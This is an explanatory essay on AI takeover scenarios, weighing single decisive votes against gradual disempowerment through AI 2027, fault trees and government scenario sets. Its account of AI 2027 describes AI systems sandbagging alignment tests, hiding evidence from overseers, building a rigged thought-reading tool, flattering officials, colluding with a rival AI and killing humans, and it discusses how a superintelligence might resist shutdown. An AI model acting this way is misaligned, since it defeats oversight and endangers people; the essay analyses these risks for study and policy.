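# Single decisive choices and gradual change in scenarios of AI takeover and recovery

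## Takeover, recovery and the question of when the outcome is decided

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use scenarios to describe, step by step, how people might lose control of AI systems, or nearly lose it and then regain it. These scenarios differ on what decides the outcome and when. In some, a handful of people make one decisive choice. In others, people lose control gradually through many small steps that each seem sensible at the time, without anyone making a choice that large.

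*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain finds signs that its most capable AI system, Agent-4, is working against it. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and return to an older model, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the ending that follows, a later system kills everyone. The scenario also has an ending in which the company slows down and some people keep control.

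*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people lose the ability to command resources or influence events, although nobody votes for this and no AI system seizes control. A firm lets AI systems choose its investments and suppliers because they decide faster and better than its managers. Competitors do the same or go out of business. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that gained from the change spend their money on shaping policy.

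The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers, notes that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varies greatly.

### Basic terms

*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. They may do it by force, or by entrenchment, becoming so embedded in the economy and the state that nobody can remove them. Similarly, a family can lose its firm to a hostile bidder, or to a manager who over twenty years becomes the only person who knows how the business works.

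Policy writers more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a classification on the difference between "costly" and "impossible". People can plan a response for cases where control can still be regained, but where it can't, only precautions taken before the event could have helped. Gruetzemacher's impossible cases include not only extinction but also humanity surviving indefinitely on the margins, with no say in its future.

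*Recovery* means that people regain effective control after a dangerous AI system or trend has appeared and before the loss is permanent. A driver who skids on ice and steers back into lane has recovered. A driver who stayed at home because of the weather has not, and in the same way a world that never built a dangerous system would have avoided the problem without recovering from anything. (Gruetzemacher uses the word more narrowly, for the rebuilding that comes after responders have contained a system and removed the threat.)

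An AI system is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its developers intended. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws a parallel with policing. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and a police force under pressure to reduce the reported figure can do so by suppressing complaints. Misalignment may also be hard to detect, because a system that seeks influence has every reason to behave well during testing. This is why the committee in *AI 2027* has only circumstantial evidence. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term "alignment" to economies, cultures and states, meaning how far these satisfy what people want. They argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, since the economy as a whole could still drift away from human interests.

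*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Slow and fast takeoffs may reach the same level of ability, but only a slow one leaves time to prepare. Speed also affects where the trouble happens. Christiano's picture of failure assumes that AI is already at work across much of society, and he accepts that with a fast enough takeoff the same problems would occur inside one AI laboratory. A scenario set in a small committee fits that second case better.

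A *branch point* is the moment in a written scenario where the story splits into two or more futures. A *point of no return* is the time in the world itself after which people can no longer realistically change the outcome, whether or not anyone notices. A plane flying out over the ocean passes one when it no longer has enough fuel to get home. In a short 2020 post, *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that people who ask when AI will take over should ask when the point of no return will come, because it might fall years before any AI system holds political power. He allowed that people might also lose influence over the future over several years rather than on a single day.

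The point where a scenario branches may not be its point of no return. Authors may put the branch at a vote or a summit because that makes a clear story, even if the real chance to change the outcome passed earlier or several more chances are still to come. *AI 2027* is an example of the latter. In the scenario, two months after the committee's vote, OpenBrain's next system considers an open coup but holds back because humans could probably still switch it off.

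### Sudden harm, single causes and single decisions

Discussions of AI risk tend to conflate whether the harm arrives suddenly, whether it has one cause or many, and whether one human decision could have prevented it. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) is an example. She describes a conventional "decisive" hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is abrupt and has one identifiable cause, the creation of a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Her alternative is an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms interact and weaken society until some trigger brings collapse. The contrast has been influential and is useful, but each hypothesis combines a claim about speed with a claim about the number of causes, and readers can infer little from either about what any particular person could have done.

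How fast a takeover seems depends on who is watching. In the comments under his 2019 essay, Christiano wrote that his slow scenario covers the last period in which people could have acted, and that this period might seem brief to an onlooker. He guessed that an open takeover by robots might follow within about a year. A later historian might well describe as a single event what people living through it would call gradual. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges that loss of control is "most likely to emerge gradually rather than instantaneously". This claim is about pace and is compatible with any view on causes or decisions.

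Some classifications already describe causes along separate dimensions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) scores each risk separately on dimensions such as intent, the number of agents involved and whether effects are linear. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, with no single defining event. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the number of AI systems involved as independent of whether the loss of control is accidental or intentional.

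The question about decisions is how much difference it would have made if people had chosen differently. A decision's *pivotality* is the difference it makes to the probability of catastrophe, all else being equal. Suppose that catastrophe has a probability of 70% if a committee votes to continue and 30% if it votes to stop. The vote then has a pivotality of 40 percentage points. If the figures were 70% and 65%, the vote would be nearly irrelevant. In a *single-fork model*, one decision accounts for most of the difference between good and catastrophic outcomes.

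A single decision can cause slow harm. Suppose a town council votes narrowly to lay lead water pipes. The poisoning takes decades and no day stands out, yet one vote the other way would have prevented it. One of Kokotajlo's examples of a point of no return is a somewhat similar case, set in a slow takeoff. AI systems have spread through the economy, and so much money depends on them that political opposition rules out slowing down. The people who saw the danger wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. The useful choices came early, well before the visible harm. Kokotajlo does not claim that any one of them would have been enough, so the example is better evidence that early choices matter than that a single choice decides the outcome.

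Kasirzadeh's own illustration, set in 2040, shows the reverse combination. The end is quick. An AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. But years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment had already made society brittle, and she argues that a modest shock can bring down a system in that condition. If so, officials who stopped this attack would probably have gained little more than time. Christiano describes a similar sequence, in which society grows so dependent on automated systems that it could not survive many of them failing together, and a war or natural disaster then sets off a cascade of failures.

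In *AI 2027*, one vote precedes months in which officials grant the AI more and more autonomy because it has proved so useful to them. This also complicates the distinction, common in policy documents, between passive and active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), following an earlier edition of the international report, describes loss as passive when people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, and as active when AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. Active and passive do not simply correspond to sudden and slow, since in *AI 2027* the system deceives people the whole time while they willingly delegate to it.

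### A short chronology

The idea of a decisive moment owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants argued over whether the United States had held such a lead in 1945, when it alone possessed atomic bombs, and could not agree even with hindsight. Christiano, commenting there, accepted that very fast gains in capability could produce such an advantage, but saw little reason to think AI would be exceptional without them. His 2019 essay described what failure might look like if progress is less abrupt. Both lines of thought received much fuller treatment in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January, Kasirzadeh's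 appeared in a philosophy journal, and *AI 2027* depicted the decisive moment as a vote on a specific date. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) replaced the one dominant company of *AI 2027* with a leader and two rivals a month behind. In July 2026 the group called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and its *AI 2040* describes how such a policy might delay superintelligence by a decade. In August, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objected that the gradual accounts show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and argued that conflict and resistance would make the path branch and sometimes reverse.

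### Where effort should go

The answer matters because it affects what work is needed. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes that many bodies monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She would use both approaches together, but budgets and political attention are limited. Anyone who believes that one committee meeting will decide the outcome has good reason to care most about who sits on the committee and what evidence it receives.

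Kulveit and colleagues emphasize measuring how much influence people have already lost and protecting what remains. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* argues for concentrating on power-seeking systems instead, because an AI that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. This argument supports giving priority to the worst cases but does not show that they are the most likely.

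Emergency planning divides along similar lines. Against an adversary that adapts, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating measures that officials authorise and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, comparable to trading halts on a stock exchange, so that people make the decision beforehand, in calmer conditions. The comparison fits a runaway interaction between trading programs well. It fits less well with decades of growing dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher also classes as accidental, because a workforce that has lost its skills cannot resume work the next morning as a stock exchange can.

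Kokotajlo wrote his post partly with career planning in mind, because work that takes many years to have an effect may come too late if the point of no return is early. Governments often need forecasts to show how their decisions would affect outcomes, but often don't get this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, observes that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly for this reason. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given course of action would change that probability. The report recommends conditional questions, such as how the path of AI would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy. A scenario with two endings is one way to pose such a question, but the answer depends heavily on what its writers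 held fixed when they created the two branches.

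## How branching scenarios are written

### Writing forward from the present

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, repeating this many times until they had a story they found plausible. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

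For the early years, the writers mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays a company, a government or another actor and pursues that actor's goals. The exercises help because a writer working alone decides how everybody behaves and can easily have a rival do something convenient for the story. Four of the writers supplied the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

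This process produced the ending in which the committee keeps using Agent-4. The writers then returned to the committee's decision and wrote the other ending, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that this was harder, because the writers were now aiming for a good result from a difficult starting position.

The authors wrote the first branch as the course of events that seemed most plausible to them, and the second as the one most likely to leave humans in control, given the same start. Similarly, a doctor might describe the usual course of an untreated disease and then describe a treated patient who recovered. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they wouldn't show how much the treatment helps, because that also depends on how many treated patients died. *AI 2027* gives no figure for how often a vote to slow down would still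 end in catastrophe, so readers can't calculate the vote's pivotality by comparing the endings.

### What the authors claim for their fork

*AI 2027* says in an appendix that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. In the story, AI speeds up AI research from 2027, and its authors think progress that year could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. At the committee's vote, where the story forks, they add that from there on they are guessing at the strategy of AI systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They explored many other branches while writing, say they are "not particularly attached" to this one, and invite readers to write their own version from wherever the story first goes wrong.

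The dates are also less firm than the title suggests. According to a November 2025 note on the *AI 2027* website, 2027 had been the forecasters' most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people), and their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year a smaller one, has 2027 as the most likely year but still thinks the arrival probably won't happen then.

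Another appendix states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The authors think voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but they don't endorse many of the other choices people make in either branch. Their recommendation is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as what should happen rather than what will. On its opening page, *AI 2040* describes the earlier scenario as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". By that description, the committee was choosing between two bad outcomes, one much worse than the other.

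### Sets of contrasting futures

Governments more often want several futures to plan against than one best guess. The usual reason, given in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, is that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions, so it is safer to evaluate a strategy across several plausible worlds.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, uses a method the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team first chose five "critical uncertainties", which are important factors that nobody can predict well: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how widely people adopt it, and geopolitics. For each factor they defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that did not make sense together, which left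 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote full narratives only after the vote. For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, making six factors, and scored each on a scale from 1 to 5.

In one of the resulting scenarios, Slow Burn, progress slows and AI displaces few workers. In another, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and AIs with concealed goals have significant control over critical systems. The office doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. It expects the real future to include elements of each, and possibly to move from one to another. It also leaves out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it performs. This is sensible for testing policies, but it means that no British decision can determine which scenario occurs,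 so the scenarios aren't evidence that British policy makes no difference.

To write its AI scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement restricting the most advanced models. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. Staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten. After several rounds of comments from 20 experts, they published five scenarios, which range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, with multiple endings.

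The group left out worlds in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it considered these worlds unlikely. The number of alarming scenarios in the set therefore doesn't show how likely such outcomes are.

The group also wanted factors that were as independent of each other as possible, so it dropped job loss, which it saw as merely a consequence of AI's abilities. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of combinations. But for Kulveit and colleagues, job loss is also a cause, because it takes away the political influence people could have used to protect their position. Feedback of this kind is hard to represent with independent factors, so the method probably represents abrupt dangers better than gradual ones.

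Sets of futures can also contain forks. Where two of the Centre for Future Generations' storylines began in the same way, its writers used the same opening text until a "distinctive event" separated them. The first draft of its Arms Race scenario assumed that escalating competition between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some review feedback pointed instead to a long, polarised stand-off, so the writers kept both as separate endings. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* branches when AI can match the best human programmers, and its branches differ in takeoff speed. A fork like that reflects uncertainty about the technology and doesn't require anyone in the story to face a choice.

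### Fault trees and branch graphs

Safety engineers often work backward from an accident. To build a *fault tree*, they ask what would have to be true for the accident to happen, then ask the same about each of those conditions. They join conditions with an "and" if all of them are needed, or with an "or" if any one would be enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017), by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, applies this method to AI and also marks where people could intervene.

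As a small example with invented numbers, suppose that AI takeover requires a company to build a misaligned system (50% likely) *and* that nobody stops it. Nobody stops it if tests miss the problem (40% likely) *or* if tests catch it and the company's leaders carry on anyway (50% likely if tests catch it). The probability that nobody stops the system is then 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7, and the probability of takeover is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

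The tree also shows how much the leaders' decision affects the probability of takeover. If the leaders are certain to carry on, the probability is 50%. If they are certain to stop, it falls only to 20%, because the tests may still miss the problem. The difference of 30 percentage points is the decision's pivotality.

Suppose a story set in this world opens after the company has built the misaligned system and the tests have caught it. Takeover is then certain if the leaders carry on and impossible if they stop, so the same decision has a pivotality of 100 points. That figure is correct for someone sitting in the meeting where the leaders decide, which is the point of view *AI 2027* takes. The smaller figure is also correct, but for someone deciding years earlier whether to spend money on better tests or on better leadership, who doesn't yet know whether the meeting will ever take place.

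Some analysts draw a *directed graph* instead, with arrows running from conditions to their effects. Paths in a graph can rejoin, which is an advantage over a story with two endings, where the branches normally stay apart. If a company pauses for six months and a competitor builds the same dangerous system in the meantime, the outcome is nearly the same as if the company hadn't paused, and a graph makes this easy to see.

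Both methods are weak here because the probabilities have to come from judgement. An engineer can look up how often a valve fails, but nobody has comparable records for misaligned superintelligence. A tree also omits whatever its builders failed to think of. The main benefit at present is probably that building one makes people write down which conditions they think are necessary.

### Scenario scrutiny

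A scenario can also test a policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone who recommends a policy to try to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals would fail this test.

One of its examples is the aim of beating China to advanced AI. If the United States wins by a year, the scenario's writer has to describe what it does with that year, and people who favour the race often have no answer. Another is retraining workers who lose their jobs. This helped in earlier periods of automation, but an AI that can do any mental work may also be able to do the jobs the workers are retraining for. The group also considers laws that make developers liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, such a law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it would do little to help a committee that fears both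 its own AI system and a competitor two months behind.

The group found a problem in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could match the best human programmers. While writing this, the group realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. So it went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology. The group says it changed its policy priorities as a result.

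To catch wishful thinking, the group recommends asking whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. One commenter objected that leaders often act from pride or whim, and that a public insult from a foreign leader could shift American policy although no national interest had changed. The group partly addresses this in a footnote, where it accepts that people don't always act in their own interests but wants the writer to give the reason. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* made a similar criticism of *AI 2040*, comparing it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside.

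Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which helps to weed out bad bids but doesn't settle who should get the contract. For smaller policies, it suggests that the writer also find a story in which the policy matters, then ask how likely that story is and how much the expected course of events had to change to produce it. This is close to asking about pivotality, and would be a useful check on any scenario with a fork in it.

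### How the form can create the fork

The easiest way to write two endings from one beginning is to have them diverge at a single event, which has to look as if it could have gone either way. The 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* does this well, but no trend in computing power implies a result of 6–4. The scenario could have used a 9–1 vote with the same consequences, but readers would probably have thought the outcome close to inevitable.

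Readers also follow people more easily than trends. A meeting has named participants, an argument and a result, but the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no such scene. A writer could invent one, perhaps a parliament rejecting a tax on automated firms, but the story would suggest that the vote was what mattered. This is a reason to expect single decisive choices to be more common in scenarios than in reality, even if every writer is careful.

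A scenario that branches late can obscure earlier points where events could have gone differently. *AI 2027* has several of these before the committee meets. China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, which makes Agent-4 much harder to remove later. The scenario also assumes that by 2027 the leading AI systems no longer reason in readable English. *AI 2027* says that if they still did, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

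AI 2027 branches at a committee vote, which happens only because OpenBrain's researchers notice that something is wrong with Agent-4. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" such scheming would go undetected. In that case there would be no memo, no leak to the newspapers and no vote, and the company would carry on without anyone having decided to take the risk. The branch point may therefore belong to one of the more fortunate versions of the story.

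A fork in a scenario is weak evidence that the real outcome would depend on a single decision, because a writer with two endings needs a fork anyway. The vote could still be important if it took place.

### The probability of a whole story

Detail makes a story easier to believe and also less likely to be true in full. Take five steps loosely based on *AI 2027*:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
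2. The best of them is misaligned.
3. Its developers notice.
4. A competitor is close enough behind to make stopping look costly.
5. The developers carry on.

Suppose each step in a scenario has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the chance that the first five all happen is about 33%. Someone who finds every step of a five-step scenario convincing should therefore still expect the scenario to be wrong about two times out of three. With twenty steps, the chance that they all happen would be about 1%.

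The words "given that all the earlier ones have happened" matter because earlier steps in a story often make later ones more likely. A company reckless enough to reach step four is more likely than an average company to take step five, so a critic who multiplies together the chances for average companies will get a figure that is too low.

The 33% is also the chance of this route only, and other routes may lead to the same outcome. Suppose a critic gives step three only 50%, because the developers will probably notice nothing. That lowers the chance of the whole scenario to 20%, but a company that notices nothing has no reason to stop, so AI takeover becomes, if anything, more likely. People who argue that a scenario is improbable because it has many steps often overlook this. The number of steps is a good reason to doubt that events will follow the scenario closely, but a much weaker reason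 to doubt that they will end in the same way.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges most of these problems. It notes that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about, and that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It thinks the biggest risk is perhaps becoming too attached to one scenario, partly because people tend to find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Its remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, and to prefer policies that would work in most of them.

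### The case for being specific

The best defence of detailed scenarios is that they make disagreements specific. Someone who disagrees with the five steps above can say that step two is wrong and explain why, while someone who disagrees with the statement that AI is dangerous can only disagree in general. *AI 2027* invited such criticism and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It also argued that specific predictions make it possible to judge years later who was right.

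The criticism of *AI 2040* shows how a detailed scenario can draw precise objections. Under that plan, the world keeps building computing capacity while governments keep most of it away from research into more capable AI. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, reports an objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra capacity "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn all of it to that research if the agreement broke down. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, suggests a version that limits computing capacity instead. It would be hard to make such a precise objection to a general call for international cooperation. Larsen also complains that nobody has publicly worked out competing plans in comparable depth, so contradictions in them may have gone unnoticed.

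The record so far gives some support to forward narration. In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping American export controls on AI chips. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of AI coding agents in early 2026, though as a co-author he is not an independent judge. These successes mostly concern technology, and those of *AI 2027* fall in the period its authors considered better grounded. They are good evidence that careful writers can project trends a few years ahead, but little evidence that such writers can identify the decision on which the outcome depends, which in *AI 2027* is a vote set in October 2027.

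Officials can use sets of futures without probabilities to look for weaknesses in a policy, as the Government Office for Science intends, but such sets are hard to check against events. The Office's five scenarios overlap, have no probabilities and may turn into one another, so almost any state of the world in 2030 would be compatible with them.

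## The view that one decision settles the outcome

Writers have their own reasons for putting a decisive choice in a story, but there is also a serious argument that one decision could settle the outcome of a real AI transition. The argument rests on claims about AI and who controls it, and does not depend on any scenario.

Few people hold this view without qualification. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar view as common among people who expect superintelligence. They think outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on whether people manage to align AI, whereas the paper argues for preparing for a much wider range of developments. The single-decision view adds that at some point a small group will have to decide whether to keep using a system that may already be misaligned.

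People who hold this view would argue that once AI does most of the research that improves AI, progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months is a very large lead in ability. The leading company keeps its best system to itself, so a small group decides how to use it. If the system is misaligned, that group may get a warning, but only weeks or months before the system becomes too capable for anyone to control or remove. In their view, the outcome then depends on how the group responds to the warning.

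### The four premises

The argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. *AI 2027* measures this with a multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms that OpenBrain makes in one week with AI's help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and about 50 in September. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

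Without this acceleration, a committee that chose wrongly in October would face a system in December only slightly better than the one it had worried about, and could change its mind. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several of critics' reasons to expect less acceleration, including diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and a lack of support for the assumed growth rates. *AI 2027* accepts that there are limits, and says that if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI working 100 times faster would run out after about 18 to 37 days. The single-decision view is compatible with such limits because it requires only one burst of progress large enough to make a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

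The argument also depends on a few people controlling the leading system. In *AI 2027*, the only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies. If ten companies had comparable systems, a vote at one of them would settle little, because the other nine might carry on.

A competitor only two months behind makes this premise less plausible. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power, and that slightly weaker AIs may be able to resist the leader. However, a second AI protects people only if it has some reason to take their side. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI is strong enough to matter, but it is also misaligned and makes a deal with its American counterpart at humanity's expense.

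For one decision to settle the outcome, the time between the warning and the loss of control must also be short. Otherwise, people could correct a bad decision at the next meeting. Suppose a committee reviews the matter once a month and has a 40% chance of stopping each time. The chance that it never stops is 60% if it meets once before the loss of control, but only 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, if it meets twelve times. These figures are correct only if the votes are independent, and real votes are not fully independent. Members who voted to carry on have a reason to defend that decision, and each quiet month seems to prove them right. A long warning period may therefore help less than the figures suggest, but it would still help.

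In *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky allows that people might solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries. He fears that the "first critical try" will be the only one, because a failure would leave nobody able to try again.

That fear depends on the last premise, that people cannot dislodge a superior system. If they can, a vote to continue is a serious mistake, but one that people can later correct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several ways of stopping a superintelligence that already exists, such as exploiting its need for human resources, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. It judges all of them unpromising because a superintelligence could do more than these methods allow for. Such a system would probably find ways to get resources without human help, could gain access to weapons by hacking, and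 would prepare for an attempt to shut it down.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) replies that intelligence does not make a system invulnerable. A superintelligence may need physical equipment that doesn't exist yet. However intelligent it is, that equipment would take time to build, and people could still frustrate its plans in the meantime. This seems right, and *AI 2027* includes such a period. But the delay helps people only if they know they are in danger, and a capable system that needed more time would have a strong reason to appear harmless.

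The four premises are not independent. Fast research shortens the warning period and makes the leading system harder to remove, so somebody who doubts the first premise should also have less confidence in the third and fourth. The argument needs all four. The fault tree by Barrett and Baum has the same structure, with six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. A takeoff must be possible, somebody must start one, and containment must fail. People must also fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. There would normally be six places to intervene, but on the single-decision view, most of the conditions already hold by the time of the warning, and one choice remains.

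### The vote on Agent-4

*AI 2027* describes such a choice in detail. In September 2027 the older model Agent-3, which helps to monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise ought to make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been devoting some of its ability to doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes that detect patterns in Agent-4's internal activity also show it "thinking" about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

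None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes give false alarms, and the noise result could be one of the many oddities that AI researchers never explain. The safety team has deliberately built misaligned models and found that the company's methods could not reliably detect or correct them. OpenBrain would therefore probably miss a scheming system, but this doesn't show that it has one. Less worried colleagues add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could surely do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it.

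The safety researchers set out their concerns in an internal memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas OpenBrain's executives, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House, worried about both misalignment and how powerful OpenBrain has become, expands an existing contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

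The safety researchers put their case to the committee. Their opponents answer that if OpenBrain slows down, it will lose its lead over DeepCent, the Chinese company, unless the government sabotages DeepCent's work or negotiates a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

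Committee members who agree on the probabilities could still split on this decision if they disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two members both think continuing carries a 20% risk of AI takeover and stopping carries a 60% risk of losing the lead to China. If one thinks losing the lead would be half as bad as a takeover, she treats stopping as equivalent to a 30% risk of takeover and votes to continue. If the other thinks it would be a quarter as bad, he treats stopping as equivalent to a 15% risk and votes to stop.

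The two endings share the same story until the committee votes. In one it votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, a difference of two members out of ten. The vote to slow down is partly a response to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the other ending. Nothing in the shared story explains why two members decided differently.

If two votes decide humanity's future, though, so does anything that could have changed two votes. A clearer test result might have changed them, as might a different chief executive or the appointment of two other officials. Several earlier events are therefore about as pivotal as the vote, so someone who accepts the single-decision view has no particular reason to put all their effort into the meeting.

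### From the vote to 2030

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4 now has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while the company has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the project. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, which it gives the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

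Agent-5 begins work in November. It learns from the company's messages and emails what kind of evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. It also builds a rigged tool for reading the thoughts of AI models, which is accurate in every test but always reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. The committee gives it more autonomy. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' argument that AI systems are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

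By December, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours a day. It gives excellent advice, arranges favours between politicians and slightly understates the arguments for anything that would limit its influence. The economy is booming. *AI 2027* calls December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, although almost nobody in the story notices.

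There is still no violence. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and people who lose their jobs receive generous support. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying AI weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about America in Beijing. Both countries let AI run special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace agreement, which is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and replace those AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. People live comfortably, and politicians and managers go through the motions of their old jobs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

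In *AI 2027*, the last month of plausible control comes about two months after the committee's vote, and the killing comes roughly two and a half years after that. During most of that time, people hand over authority willingly, for reasons that seem good to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same dependence and loss of bargaining power, though in *AI 2027* a single system guides the process from early on. Someone who saw only the events from 2028 onward would see a gradual loss of control and might never learn about the vote.

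Later decisions also pose a problem for the single-decision view, because they show that the October vote was not the last chance to change the outcome. The committee could have refused Agent-5 more autonomy in November, and the President could have accepted China's offer. Both decisions came before the scenario's date for the end of plausible human control.
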